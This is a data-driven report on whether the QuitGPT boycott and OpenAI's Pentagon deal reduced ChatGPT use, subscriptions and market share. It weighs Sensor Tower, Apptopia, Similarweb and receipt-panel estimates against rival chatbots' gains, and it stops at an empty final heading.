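App data show no clear drop in ChatGPT use while QuitGPT's count climbed to 700,000. In the four days after OpenAI announced the Pentagon deal, Americans deleted the app about three times as often as usual. Daily U.S. use of the app kept falling for months afterwards, but the decline had begun the previous autumn, and ChatGPT lost market share no faster in the two months after the deal than before it. By October, visits to its website were close to their record again.

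### How analytics firms estimate app use

OpenAI doesn't publish how many people delete ChatGPT, and neither do Apple and Google, which run the app stores. Analytics firms estimate the number by recording which apps a panel of people install, open and remove, then scaling the results up to a whole country or the world. Most of the figures quoted about the boycott come from one such firm, Sensor Tower. It says it tracks 5 million consumers worldwide, according to Muppidi's *ChatGPT Nears 900 Million Weekly Active Users But Gemini is Catching Up*. The panel is huge but not random, so the firm has to correct for groups it underrepresents, and outsiders can't check the corrections.

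Panel data on uninstalls can't show why someone deleted ChatGPT or whether they also cancelled a subscription. They may have been clearing space, and they may have reinstalled the app a week later.

People who uninstalled the app may also have kept using ChatGPT in a web browser. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), a marketing agency's compilation of estimates from the web analytics firm Similarweb, gives ChatGPT 106.1 million US users on the web in May 2026 and 63.7 million on the app, with some people in both groups. Sensor Tower's *State of Web 2026* (2026) defines a "true audience" that counts each person once across app, mobile web and desktop. But the firm's published figures for the days after the Pentagon deal treat the app and the website separately, so they can't show how many people only switched from one to the other.

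Web figures alone are also a poor measure of ChatGPT use. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reported an estimate of 61.35 billion ChatGPT sessions on web and app in September 2026, about ten times the web visits Similarweb recorded that month. Graphite and Similarweb may define a session differently, but app users evidently open ChatGPT very often.

These firms also disagree about how many users there are. *GenAI Chatbots* (Blacker, 2026), a monthly brief from the analytics firm Apptopia, reported that Meta AI had 2 million daily US app users and 18% of the market in July. That implies about 11 million daily users for all chatbot apps, but Similarweb's figure for ChatGPT's app alone is 63.7 million. Similarweb's figure is presumably monthly, which explains some of the gap but probably not all of it.

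Even one firm's estimates can shift. Apptopia's January brief put ChatGPT's share of daily US app users at about 35%, but its May brief put the January share at 45.3% and described it as falling. The firm must have changed its method or its list of apps. Changes within one consistent series are therefore more useful than any single total, and converting a percentage into a number of people is risky.

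### Before the Pentagon deal

The most relevant period for the 700,000 claim is 28 January to 27 February. Over those days, US downloads of ChatGPT rose by an average of 2% a day and uninstalls by an average of 9% a day, according to Sensor Tower's blog post *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026).

Both numbers make more sense as simple averages of each day's percentage change than as steady growth rates. Compounded over 30 days, they would mean that downloads rose by 80% and uninstalls multiplied by thirteen, which is hard to believe. A simple average of daily changes comes out positive for almost any series that fluctuates, even without overall growth. If downloads go from 100 to 122 and back to 100, the two changes are +22% and −18%, which average +2%.

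So the 2% gives no sign that downloads fell, but it isn't good evidence that they rose either. Downloads are also a poor test of a boycott by existing users, who already have the app and could delete it without changing the number of downloads.

Daily use is a better test, and ChatGPT's was falling. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), the brief for March, found that the app had lost daily US users for four straight months through February. Its share among the seven largest chatbot apps fell from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February.

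The drop from January to February was about 3 points, a fraction of a point more than average. That difference is well within the error of a panel estimate, and the losses began around November, three months before QuitGPT existed. The campaign could still have contributed to the January-to-February drop.

Apptopia groups people by how often they use AI apps. The share of its middle group who stopped using them altogether jumped to 22.7% in February, then fell back. Although a boycott might cause such a jump, QuitGPT asked people to leave only ChatGPT and suggested other AI apps to replace it. Anyone who followed that advice on their phone would still have been using an AI app, and so would not be counted in the 22.7%.

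ChatGPT's average daily web traffic in February was 4% below its level in the record month, October 2025. The Decoder reported Similarweb's estimate of 5.35 billion visits worldwide in February, the bottom of the range that Momentic gives for July 2025 to October 2026. That was 13% below the October 2025 total of 6.17 billion, but February has three fewer days. The daily averages were 191 million visits in February and 199 million in October 2025.

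These data are too coarse to detect a boycott of the size the organisers claimed, so they don't rule one out. If all 700,000 people in the campaign's count had been Americans who deleted the app, ChatGPT would have lost about 1% of its US app users, by Similarweb's estimate. The analytics firm Appfigures estimated that people downloaded the app 45 million times in November 2025 (Ariel, *The Battle for AI Supremacy*). That is 1.5 million downloads a day worldwide, so new users could have replaced 700,000 departures in about half a day. A daily count of US uninstalls for February would be the best place to look for the campaign's effect, but Sensor Tower published only the average change.

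### The weekend after the deal

The picture changed on Saturday 28 February, the first full day after the deal became public. Lee's post gives these changes from one day to the next:

| Measure | Saturday 28 February | Sunday 1 March | Monday 2 March | Tuesday 3 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US uninstalls | +295% | not given | not given | +8% |
| US downloads | −13% | −5% | not given | not given |
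| US daily active users (app) | −13% | −5% | not given | not given |
| US website visits | −16% | not given | not given | not given |
| One-star reviews, US App Store | +775% | +100% | +480% | not given |
| Worldwide downloads | not given | −4% | −3% | not given |
| Worldwide daily active users (app) | not given | not given | +3% | not given |

Several publications misread the widely reported 295% rise in uninstalls. It means that Saturday's uninstalls were almost four times Friday's.

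Sensor Tower's 9% was a change in the number of uninstalls, but two articles described it as an uninstall rate. Cyber Daily's *ChatGPT uninstalls skyrocket 295% following DOD deal* (2026) wrote that the usual rate was 9% and "now sits at 295 per cent", as if both were shares of users, though no app can lose more than 100% of its users. Politis' *ChatGPT Uninstalls in US Surge 295% After DoD Partnership Announcement* described the earlier level as "daily uninstall rates of around 9 per cent". An app that lost 9% of its users every day would have only 6% of them left after a month.

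Comparing a single Saturday with a single Friday is also unreliable, since the Friday could have been unusually quiet. Sensor Tower's longer comparison is more useful. From 28 February to 3 March, average daily uninstalls were three times the average for the previous 30 days, an increase of 200%. They were still rising on the Tuesday, so the increase wasn't limited to Saturday.

Four days at three times the normal level produce twelve normal days' worth of uninstalls, eight more than usual. The number of extra uninstalls depends on the normal level, which Sensor Tower did not publish. It would be 400,000 if 50,000 Americans delete ChatGPT on a normal day, and two million if 250,000 do.

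In *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*, Ekpotu (2026) wrote that OpenAI had lost "millions of its loyal customers in a single weekend" because of the deal. Sensor Tower's figures don't support that. Even over all four days, two million extra uninstalls would require a normal level of at least 250,000 a day. That is about 7.5 million a month, or 12% of ChatGPT's US app users by Similarweb's count. This isn't impossible, as Apptopia found that half of the people who use AI apps only occasionally stop in any given month, but such users are hardly loyal customers.

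### Reviews, downloads and daily use that weekend

One-star reviews rose even more steeply than uninstalls. Sensor Tower did give a total for these, over 5,000 on Monday, and the daily changes imply roughly 860 on Sunday, 430 on Saturday and 50 on Friday. A hundredfold rise in three days is a sign of anger, but about 5,000 people is a small share of the tens of millions in the country who use the app, and people can post a review and keep using it. Five-star reviews fell by half over the weekend and by another 42% on Monday.

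By Sunday, US downloads were only about 6% below Thursday's level. They had jumped by 14% on Friday, so Saturday's 13% drop brought them back to about where they were on Thursday, and they fell another 5% on Sunday. Lee's post describes download growth as "directly correlated" with news of the partnership, but two days of declines are weak evidence for that, especially since Saturday's was mostly a reversal of Friday's unexplained jump.

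ChatGPT's daily users fell by 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday, leaving Sunday's total about 17% below Friday's. But people use ChatGPT for work and study, so use tends to dip at weekends anyway. A fairer comparison is with the week before, when US daily users were only 2% higher, according to Lee's post.

It isn't clear which days that comparison covers. The post gives the earlier date as 23 February, a Monday. If the firm compared Sunday with that Monday, use must have been 19% higher on Friday than on Monday, which would be unusual for an app that people use daily. The 2% more likely compares one weekend with another, or one week's average with the next. In either case, most of the drop from Friday was the usual weekend dip, and the loss of daily users was small.

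The same ambiguity matters more for the website. US visits on Sunday were 17% below "the previous week", again dated 23 February. If the comparison is with that Monday, the fall could just be the difference between weekday and weekend traffic. If it is with the previous Sunday, the fall is a week-on-week drop far larger than any effect in the app data.

Uninstalls can triple while daily users fall by only 2%, because very few users delete an app on a normal day and three times that number is still small. Some of the people who deleted ChatGPT that weekend probably hadn't opened it for weeks, so their leaving wouldn't change the number of daily users.

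The backlash was also largely American. Worldwide, daily users rose by 3% on Monday as people went back to work, and downloads fell by only a few per cent. ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash* put the app's daily users at 250.5 million worldwide.

### Uninstalls in March and April

The technology site The Verge published the next Sensor Tower figures on 29 April, in *ChatGPT downloads are slowing* (Bonifield, 2026). Uninstalls were 413% higher in March than a year before, and 132% higher in April. Growth in monthly active users had slowed from 168% in January to 78% in April. Downloads over the previous few months were up 14%.

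These are year-over-year changes, so they can't be compared with February's day-over-day figures. The 295% figure compares a Saturday with the day before, and the 413% figure compares a month with the same month of 2025, so the higher number doesn't show that the exodus was growing.

Uninstalls also rise when an app gains users. If ChatGPT had 78% more monthly users in April 2026 than in April 2025, and each was as likely to delete it as before, uninstalls would have risen by 78% even without the boycott or the Pentagon deal. They rose by 132%, so uninstalls per user were about 30% higher than a year before (2.32 / 1.78 ≈ 1.30).

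The same calculation for March requires that month's user growth, which the article doesn't give. If growth was between January's 168% and April's 78%, uninstalls per user were 1.9 to 2.9 times as high as in March 2025. That is still a big increase and suggests the surge continued well beyond the four days in Lee's post before fading in April.

This correction works only if the uninstall and user figures cover the same region. Sensor Tower's February uninstall figures covered the United States, and Bonifield's article doesn't specify a region for March and April. The user growth is probably worldwide, because it fits the global series that Tech Digest reported, in which monthly users were up 180% in November 2025. If the uninstalls are American and the users are worldwide, the correction is too large, because the number of US users was probably growing more slowly. If that number hadn't grown,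 uninstalls per user would have been five times as high in March and 2.3 times as high in April.

Monthly active users are also only a stand-in for the number of phones with the app. Many people download a chatbot, try it and forget about it. These unused copies pile up as an app gets older, and clearing them out would raise uninstalls per active user even if nobody had changed their mind about OpenAI.

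The most useful missing figure is the year-over-year change in uninstalls for January, before the campaign began. If uninstalls had already more than doubled from a year earlier, April's 132% increase would mean they had returned to normal. If they had barely risen in January, April's increase would still look like a lingering effect of the campaign.

The slowdown in user growth is weaker evidence of people leaving, because year-over-year growth can also fall when the previous year's numbers were good. If ChatGPT's monthly users had stayed level from January to April 2026, growth would have dropped from 168% to 78% as long as the total had risen by about half over the same months of 2025. The total was still rising. Sensor Tower had estimated 810 million monthly users in November, and its *State of AI 2026* (2026) put the app at a billion in May.

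### Daily use from spring to autumn

ChatGPT's daily use seems to have fallen in the United States even as its monthly total rose worldwide. Apptopia found that ChatGPT's share of daily US users among the chatbot apps it compared fell from 42% in February to 38.1% in April, while the total for all those apps rose by 3.8%. Together, these figures mean that ChatGPT's daily US app users fell by about 6% in two months. By May they were down 12% since the start of the year, according to Apptopia's June brief.

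ChatGPT's share fell by about 2 percentage points a month, slightly less than the 2.5 points a month it had been losing before February. In this series, the decline did not steepen in March and April, as it should have if the boycott and the Pentagon deal had permanently driven away a large part of ChatGPT's daily audience. Monthly averages can hide a change that lasts only a few days, and some of the people who left will have come back, since Apptopia found that about a quarter of lapsed users across AI apps return each month.

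ChatGPT gained US market share in June for the first time in eleven months, according to Apptopia's July brief. Its daily users fell by another 1.7%, but other apps were losing users faster. Excluding Microsoft's Copilot, which was merging with another product, daily use of the main chatbot apps had fallen by August to 13.9% below its May peak. US downloads of the top eight were 28.3% below their March high, according to Apptopia's September brief. A boycott of ChatGPT can't easily explain a summer slump across chatbot apps, especially one that also hit the apps its organisers recommended.

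Similarweb's figures for the website run later, to the end of October. They imply about 183 million visits a day worldwide in April, down 4% from 191 million in February. About a fifth of ChatGPT's web visits come from the United States, so a lasting 17% drop there would have lowered the worldwide figure by about 3%. The April figure is therefore compatible with the more alarming reading of that first Sunday in March, though many other things could also move traffic by 4%.

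Visits fell further in July, to about 176 million a day, but July had been a quiet month in 2025 as well. They recovered to 195 million a day in October, 2% below the record set a year earlier. Momentic warns that these estimates have margins of error and that Similarweb revises them, so a difference of a few per cent is weak evidence of a real change.

The recovery was stronger in the United States, where most of the anger had been. American visits to ChatGPT's website rose 14% in September and another 6% in October, which left them 14% higher than in October 2025. Some of the people who deleted the app in March may be among those visitors, but no published data tracks whether the same people who deleted the app later visited the website.

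## What happened to ChatGPT's subscriptions and total users

ChatGPT had far more users and paying subscribers in December 2026 than when QuitGPT started. The number of people paying for it, including business customers, rose by about 70% between late February and early December. Many subscribers could still have canceled in February or March, because OpenAI publishes only totals and new subscribers could have outnumbered those who left. Limited evidence suggests that subscriptions were weak in the spring, but ChatGPT's growth had already slowed the previous autumn.

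### The totals in date order

On 27 February, OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users, 50 million consumer subscribers and more than 9 million paying business users. These figures are a good baseline because they came just before the backlash over the Pentagon deal.

ChatGPT then reached a billion users on two different measures. Sensor Tower estimated that the mobile app had a billion monthly users in May, which leaves out people who only use the website. OpenAI announced a billion active users on 31 July, according to 문 (2026), in *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성*, an article on the South Korean site iNews24. This figure is presumably weekly, since the article lists it after a series of weekly totals. Two days earlier, The Information had reported that ChatGPT was approaching a billion weekly users and had over 50 million paying subscribers, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion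 Weekly Active User Milestone*.

On 2 December, OpenAI told journalists that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers. It gave these new totals at a briefing about Dots, an AI agent that handles continuing tasks for paying users. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, cites Business Insider for the numbers, and DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* cites Bloomberg for the same ones.

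| Date | Users | Paying | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 800 million weekly | not given | 문 |
| 27 February 2026 | over 900 million weekly | over 50 million consumers, plus over 9 million business users | OpenAI |
| May | 1 billion monthly, app only | not given | Sensor Tower's estimate |
| 29 July | approaching 1 billion weekly | over 50 million | The Information, via PYMNTS |
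| 31 July | 1 billion, presumably weekly | not given | OpenAI, via 문 |
| 2 December | 1.2 billion weekly | over 100 million, consumers and business users together | OpenAI, via Faisal |

ChatGPT gained about 100 million weekly users between October and late February, another 100 million by the end of July, and 200 million in the four months after that. Its growth rate was about the same in the five months after the Pentagon deal as in the months before, then more than doubled.

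These totals are too coarse to show the effect of a boycott. OpenAI announces weekly users in round hundreds of millions, and if all four million people in the campaign's later count had stopped using ChatGPT, the total would have fallen by less than half a per cent. OpenAI also chooses when to announce a milestone, so weekly use could have dipped in March and recovered by May without anyone outside the company knowing.

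### Record sign-ups

OpenAI reported record sign-ups in February, which is some evidence against the idea that the boycott had made ChatGPT unpopular. But sign-ups don't show how many people left.

ChatGPT could have had record cancellations and record subscriber growth in the same month. It normally gained about two million subscribers a month after about 1.8 million cancellations, so it must have had roughly 3.8 million sign-ups a month. If 5 million people had signed up in February and the boycott had added 700,000 cancellations to the usual 1.8 million, OpenAI would have lost 2.5 million subscribers, 39% more than usual, but still gained a net 2.5 million, more than in a normal month.

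The statement also doesn't cover the period when people would have cancelled over the Pentagon deal. January was over before QuitGPT launched, and OpenAI published the statement before the weekend when Americans began deleting the app in large numbers.

Record sign-ups also make it harder for the organisers to attribute cancellations to the boycott. Many people drop a subscription after a month or two, so a record intake in January and February would probably have led to more cancellations in March and April even without a boycott. If OpenAI ever publishes its monthly cancellations and they show a rise that spring, some of it will be from people who had only recently subscribed.

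### Comparing February with December

Faisal describes the subscriber total as roughly doubling since February, but warns that the two figures cover different groups. Kowalski (2026) makes the same point in the headline of *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paid Plans*. February's 50 million counted only consumers, while December's 100 million includes business plans.

The simplest correction is to add February's business users to its consumers, which gives 59 million. Growth from 59 million to December's 100 million is 69%. This is approximate because OpenAI gave both February numbers and the December total as "more than", and someone with a personal plan and a work account may be counted once or twice. OpenAI also hasn't said whether the December total includes education accounts.

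Even so, the number of paying users grew by 41 million in just over nine months, an average of about 147,000 a day. At that rate, ChatGPT would replace 700,000 cancelled subscriptions in five days. The share of weekly users who pay also rose, from about one in fifteen in February to one in twelve in December.

QuitGPT was aimed mainly at consumers, though, and OpenAI hasn't said how many of the 100 million they make up. The answer depends on how quickly the business side grew:

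| Business users in December | Consumer subscribers that leaves | Change in consumers since February |
|---|---|---|
| 9 million (no growth) | 91 million | +82% |
| 20 million | 80 million | +60% |
| 36 million | 64 million | +28% |
| 50 million | 50 million | none |

The 36 million row is plausible. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI called the growth report clickbait*, the number of paying business users quadrupled between September 2025 and April 2026, and another quadrupling from 9 million would give 36 million. But the number of business users would have had to grow more than fivefold for consumer subscriptions not to have grown. More consumers were very likely paying for ChatGPT in December than in February, though perhaps not nearly twice as many.

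### The flat figure in July

The July figure is less favorable to OpenAI. ChatGPT had "more than 50 million" consumer subscribers in February and still had "over 50 million" paying subscribers in late July. If it had kept gaining two million a month, it would have had about 60 million by then, and someone would presumably have reported the higher figure.

One explanation is that subscriptions stalled from March to July, when the boycott and the anger over the Pentagon deal should have had the most effect. Another is that The Information reused the last number OpenAI had published. The Next Web also used 50 million in April, and journalists often repeat an old total until a company releases a new one.

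If the July figure was up to date, ChatGPT would have grown from about 59 million paying users (assuming the number of business users hadn't changed) to 100 million in four months. That is about 10 million a month, five times its earlier rate. Some of this acceleration was probably real, since weekly users also grew much faster after July, but an outdated July figure would explain the rest more easily than real growth would.

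If the stall did happen, QuitGPT can't account for most of it. A shortfall of 10 million subscribers is fourteen times 700,000 cancellations, and fifty times the organisers' estimate of 200,000.

### What a cheaper plan does to the count

ChatGPT Go has also made OpenAI's subscriber total a worse guide to its subscription income. The Information reported a forecast that Plus would shrink to about 9 million subscribers in 2026, while Go would grow about 36-fold to 112 million. Go costs $8 a month in the US and around $5 in countries such as India.

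Suppose the 44 million Plus and 3 million Go subscribers of 2025 all paid the US price. They would have brought in about $904 million a month. The forecast mix would bring in $1.08 billion at US prices, or $740 million if every Go subscriber paid $5. So OpenAI could have increased its subscribers by a factor of 2.6 while its monthly subscription income changed by somewhere between −18% and +19%. (It was counting on advertising to make the trade worthwhile.)

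A growing subscriber total could hide a fairly expensive boycott. If an American cancels Plus and someone in India signs up for Go, the total stays the same but OpenAI receives about $15 a month less. A fall in Plus subscriptions wouldn't be good evidence of a boycott either, because a Plus subscriber may move to Go just to save money, in which case OpenAI loses $12 a month but keeps the subscriber.

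OpenAI's February announcement doesn't define "subscriber," so its total may also include people on free trials who would never have chosen to pay.

OpenAI's forecast, made before anyone had heard of QuitGPT, was for about 122 million consumer subscribers by the end of 2026. If ChatGPT had 100 million paying users in December, and at least 9 million of them were business users, it had no more than 91 million consumer subscribers, about a quarter below the forecast with a month to go. The shortfall of 31 million is about 44 times the campaign's February count. Weaker demand for Go than OpenAI had hoped for is a more likely reason than people leaving in protest.

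### The targets OpenAI missed

The organisers' best evidence of trouble inside OpenAI was the Wall Street Journal's late April report about missed sales and user targets. Some of the problems it described began before the campaign.

OpenAI aimed to reach a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025 and got there seven months late. The Journal said that ChatGPT's growth had slowed towards the end of that year, according to The Standard's *OpenAI falls short of revenue and user targets*. The Information linked the slowdown to increased competition and to users' dislike of GPT-5, released that summer. Because the slowdown began before the boycott, the boycott could at most have added to the delay.

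OpenAI missed its revenue targets in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in*, and QuitGPT was active for about two of those three months. But the Journal blamed Anthropic's gains, and The Next Web pointed to Google's Gemini taking consumers. Even 700,000 cancelled Plus plans would have amounted to less than 1% of revenue, enough to cause the miss only if OpenAI would otherwise have barely met its targets.

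The gap may have been wider, but the Journal's report didn't make its size clear. Roytburg quoted the technology analyst Gene Munster, who pointed out that the missed targets could have been ordinary internal forecasts or more ambitious goals. Munster's firm owns a stake in OpenAI, so he had a reason to play the story down, but he was right that the difference matters, because a company can miss an ambitious goal even in a very good quarter.

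Bloomberg wrote that OpenAI's subscriber defection rate "remains a challenge", which suggests that the problem wasn't new. Its summary gave neither the rate nor the date the problem began. If the boycott was working, you would expect a high defection rate in April, but ChatGPT was probably already losing between 1.6 and 2.8 million subscribers in a normal month, which could reasonably worry an executive even without a protest.

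OpenAI spokesperson Steve Sharpe called the Journal's report "clickbait" and said consumer revenue was strong, according to The Next Web. In a statement to Reuters, Sam Altman and finance chief Sarah Friar called the report "ridiculous", but the rest of their statement was about whether they agreed on buying computing power. Neither response included a cancellation figure, which would have been the easiest way to rebut the Journal's claim about defections.

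### What receipts can show

The best outside evidence on cancellations is YipitData's receipt panel, in which about 80% of people subscribed to ChatGPT at the start of 2026 were still paying at the end of June. Because YipitData compared only those two dates, we can't tell whether the other 20% left at a steady rate or all in the first week of March.

YipitData's method could also miss some boycotters. If someone subscribed directly through OpenAI, YipitData treated the subscription as active for up to 400 days unless it observed a cancellation. Someone who cancelled in March could therefore still have counted as a subscriber in June if the panel missed the cancellation. Someone who cancelled in protest but was paying again by June could also have counted as a subscriber, although that would arguably be correct.

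If the organisers' figure of 200,000 cancellations was right, and the cancellations were spread evenly across ChatGPT's subscribers, only about 170 of the roughly 8,700 panellists who stopped paying would have been boycotters, which is too few to detect in a six-month total.

Whether 80% is low depends on what retention would have been without the boycott, and the two earlier estimates lead to opposite conclusions. *State of Consumer AI 2025* put retention at 68% after a year, which works out to about 82.5% after six months if people leave at a constant rate. YipitData's 80% is about two percentage points lower, or roughly a million people out of 50 million. But the older card data that PYMNTS reported showed only 71% staying for six months, so by that measure retention had improved by nine points.

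I wouldn't put much weight on either comparison. The three estimates come from different panels, and the 71% appears to follow people from when they signed up, whereas YipitData started with everyone who was already paying. Its group would have included subscribers of several years, who were unlikely to leave. A useful test would compare the same panel over the same six months of the previous year, but YipitData hasn't published those figures.

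In the panel, people who were also paying for Claude in December were more likely to drop ChatGPT, and only 72.5% of them were still paying for it in June. They were already paying for Claude before QuitGPT existed, so the campaign didn't introduce them to it, but it may have given some of them a reason to cancel ChatGPT and keep Claude.

### Revenue

OpenAI's revenue kept growing while the boycott was most prominent. Its annualised revenue was over $20 billion for 2025 and about $25 billion in April 2026, according to The Next Web.

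This is weak evidence about consumers, because businesses accounted for about 40% of the total. Consumer revenue could have stagnated while sales to companies grew. OpenAI also launched an advertising business in February, and adverts were one of the complaints on QuitGPT's site. Within six weeks, the business reached $100 million in annualised revenue, more than twice the $48 million a year that OpenAI would have lost based on the organisers' figure of 200,000 cancellations.

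Forecasts for the whole year are harder to use. The Decoder gave a target of $30 billion, after revenue of about $13 billion in 2025. PYMNTS later reported a projection of $25 billion and put 2025 revenue at $10 billion. The lower pair of numbers may cover only part of the business, so the difference between the two forecasts isn't evidence that OpenAI lowered its expectations.

### What OpenAI has never published

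OpenAI has never published how many people cancelled ChatGPT in any week or month of 2026, or why. It certainly has the numbers, and it probably knows many of the reasons from exit surveys like the one Alfred Stephen answered.

The most useful release would be a daily count of cancelled Plus plans in the United States from January to April, with the same months of 2025 for comparison. An increase in mid-February, before the Pentagon deal, would be fairly good evidence that QuitGPT had an effect. If cancellations rose only from 28 February, the deal would be the more obvious explanation. The survey answers would help separate people who left over politics from those who disliked the price or preferred another chatbot, though many people skip such surveys.

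OpenAI might have to disclose more if it sells shares to the public. It filed confidentially for a listing in early July, according to 문, but was considering a delay until 2027. Companies that sell subscriptions often tell investors how many customers they keep, but usually by quarter. A quarterly figure would cover January, QuitGPT's launch and the Pentagon deal together.

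## Whether rival chatbots gained users

Claude gained many users around the time of the Pentagon deal, and in August its app still had at least ten times as many daily American users as at the start of the year. Gemini had made most of its gains before QuitGPT began, and Grok's growth in the United States ended soon after. But in March, ChatGPT's net loss of daily users on American phones was only about a fifth of Claude's gain, and most people with the Claude app also used ChatGPT.

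### Claude's climb

On 28 January, Claude ranked 124th in the US Apple App Store, according to Lee. By 22 February it had probably climbed into the twenties, passing about 100 apps before Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on the 26th. It reached first place on 28 February and was still there on 3 March, with ChatGPT second. Rankings exaggerate Claude's progress before the refusal, though, because an app needs far more extra downloads to go from 20th to first than from 120th to 100th.

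Claude's US downloads rose 37% on Friday 27 February and another 51% on Saturday, doubling in two days. On Monday 2 March they exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reported that Claude overtook ChatGPT on Saturday, but that was probably on Apple's chart, which leaves out Android phones. An Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*, reported that Claude led on iPhones from Saturday and on all phones on Monday.

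Lee put ChatGPT's mobile audience at still 60 times Claude's. On that Monday, Claude's daily users rose 10% worldwide and ChatGPT's rose 3%. If the 60-to-1 ratio also holds for daily users, ChatGPT added 18 times as many users that day as Claude did. ChatGPT's gain came mostly from people going back to work.

Claude had far fewer users than ChatGPT, so a boycott could matter more to it. BusinessGhana's *Claude subscriptions are rising*, a repost of a TechCrunch report, mentioned estimates of 18 million to 30 million consumer users for Claude. If all 700,000 people in QuitGPT's February count had moved to Claude, its user base would have grown by 2% to 4%. That is many times the proportion ChatGPT would have lost, but far too little to explain the growth that followed.

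In March, the Claude app's daily US users rose 167% and people downloaded it 7.4 million times, nearly three times as often as in February, according to Apptopia. The firm's monthly briefs give these shares of daily users among the main chatbot apps in the United States:

| Month | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 69.1% | 14.7% | 1.6% | not given |
| January 2026 | 45.3% | 25.2% | 15.2% | 1.5% |
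| February | 42% | 25% | 15.3% | nearly 4% |
| March | 38.7% | about 25% | 13.5% | 10% |
| April | 38.1% | about 25% | not given | 13.1% |
| May | not given | not given | not given | about 17% |
| August (with Meta AI added) | not given | 17.2% | not given | 14.4% |

Claude's share more than doubled in February, and nearly all of that month came before the Pentagon deal. The increase in March was much larger in absolute terms.

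Visits to Claude's website also grew. Momentic gives Similarweb's estimates as 290 million in February, 614 million in March and 824 million in April. Similarweb's *ChatGPT vs Claude vs Gemini vs Perplexity* (2026) describes traffic as roughly doubling in both March and April, but by Momentic's figures it more than doubled in March and grew by about a third in April.

### How many of the newcomers paid

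Paying subscribers who switch from ChatGPT to Claude matter more to both companies than free users who switch. The broadest evidence on Claude's paying customers comes from Indagari, a firm that analyses the card transactions of about 28 million US consumers. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reported that, in Indagari's data, Claude's number of paying customers and its consumer revenue each grew by roughly 75% between January and mid-May. Sign-ups spiked in March, and the gains continued afterwards.

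Indagari's data exclude Claude's business customers and free users, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Sees Surge in Subscriptions* noted when the first results came out in March. They include payments from people who buy access to Anthropic's models for their own software, which aren't chatbot subscriptions. The data show only the direction and rate of growth, and Anthropic had not published a subscriber count by June, so nobody outside the company could convert the 75% into a number of people.

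Over roughly the same period, the app's daily US users grew twelvefold. If both estimates are right, most of the new users did not pay, and the typical user who joined in March probably cost Anthropic money.

In a June press release, Sensor Tower (2026) put Claude's average revenue per mobile user in the United States at $2.76 in May, up from less than $0.50 the previous September. Revenue per user should have fallen if many free users had joined and few of them paid. One explanation for the rise is that existing customers began paying through the app rather than the website. Another is that Indagari missed some new subscribers, because a plan bought through an iPhone usually appears on a card statement as a payment to Apple. The number of paying customers may therefore have grown by more than 75%.

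### Gemini and Grok

Gemini gained more than any other chatbot from ChatGPT's early loss of share, mostly in 2025. Its share of daily app users rose by more than ten percentage points in the year to January 2026. Nolan (2026), in *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*, reported these figures on 5 February, when QuitGPT was days old. Google credited its Gemini 3 model for some of the growth, and its image generator had also gone viral.

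Google's user totals show no sign that the boycott sped up the growth of Gemini, QuitGPT's fallback recommendation. The company reported 650 million monthly users in the autumn, 750 million in early February and 950 million in late July, a gain of 100 million per quarter both before and after the campaign began. On American phones, Gemini's share stayed at about 25% from January to April, although its daily users had grown 13% by May.

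Gemini's US downloads rose 9% at the end of February, compared with a usual daily average of 2%, while Claude's were doubling. Lee pointed out that Google had no part in the Pentagon dispute. Some of the people who downloaded Gemini may have been leaving ChatGPT, but a one-off rise of 9% is within the usual range for a Friday or Saturday.

Similarweb's visit shares show more clearly that the main beneficiary of ChatGPT's losses changed from Gemini to Claude. ChatGPT's share of worldwide web visits fell by 8.6 percentage points between October 2025 and January 2026, while Gemini gained 9.3 points and Claude gained none. ChatGPT's share fell only slightly faster after QuitGPT began, losing 9.8 points between January and April, while Claude gained 5.9 and Gemini 4.1. Over the longer run, Gemini absorbed most of the web share that ChatGPT lost, according to Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026*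 (2026).

Grok had the most striking rise before the boycott, from 1.6% of daily app users to 15.2% in a year. Almost all of that growth came before QuitGPT's organisers strongly advised people against using Grok, so it doesn't show that people ignored the advice. Grok's share barely moved in February and fell to 13.5% in March. Its daily US users then kept falling until August, when a new model brought a rise of 1.9%, according to Apptopia.

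Visits to Grok's website fell from a peak of 326 million in March to 204 million in October. The campaign's advice could have contributed to the decline, but Perplexity, which QuitGPT's organisers had not singled out, lost a larger proportion of its web visits over the same months.

### The services QuitGPT recommended first

QuitGPT's own followers would be easiest to detect among new users of Confer, Alpine and Lumo, the small private services that its organisers preferred. Many people chose Claude after hearing about Anthropic and the Pentagon, but that news gave nobody a reason to try Alpine. A jump in sign-ups for these smaller services in mid-February would therefore be much better evidence of the campaign's influence than anything in Claude's figures.

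The published market data do not show whether any of the three gained users, because neither Momentic nor Apptopia includes them. Momentic ranks only chatbots with more than about 50 million web visits a month, and Apptopia compares the seven or eight largest apps.

Even a very successful campaign might not have brought them into those rankings. If the organisers were right about 200,000 cancellations, and all those people moved to Lumo and visited its website 20 times a month, Lumo would have gained 4 million monthly visits. That is less than a tenth of what Momentic requires and about 0.04% of October's total for the seven largest chatbots. Yet 200,000 new users could transform a small company. Only the companies could easily show whether anything like that happened.

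### Why a rival's gain need not be ChatGPT's loss

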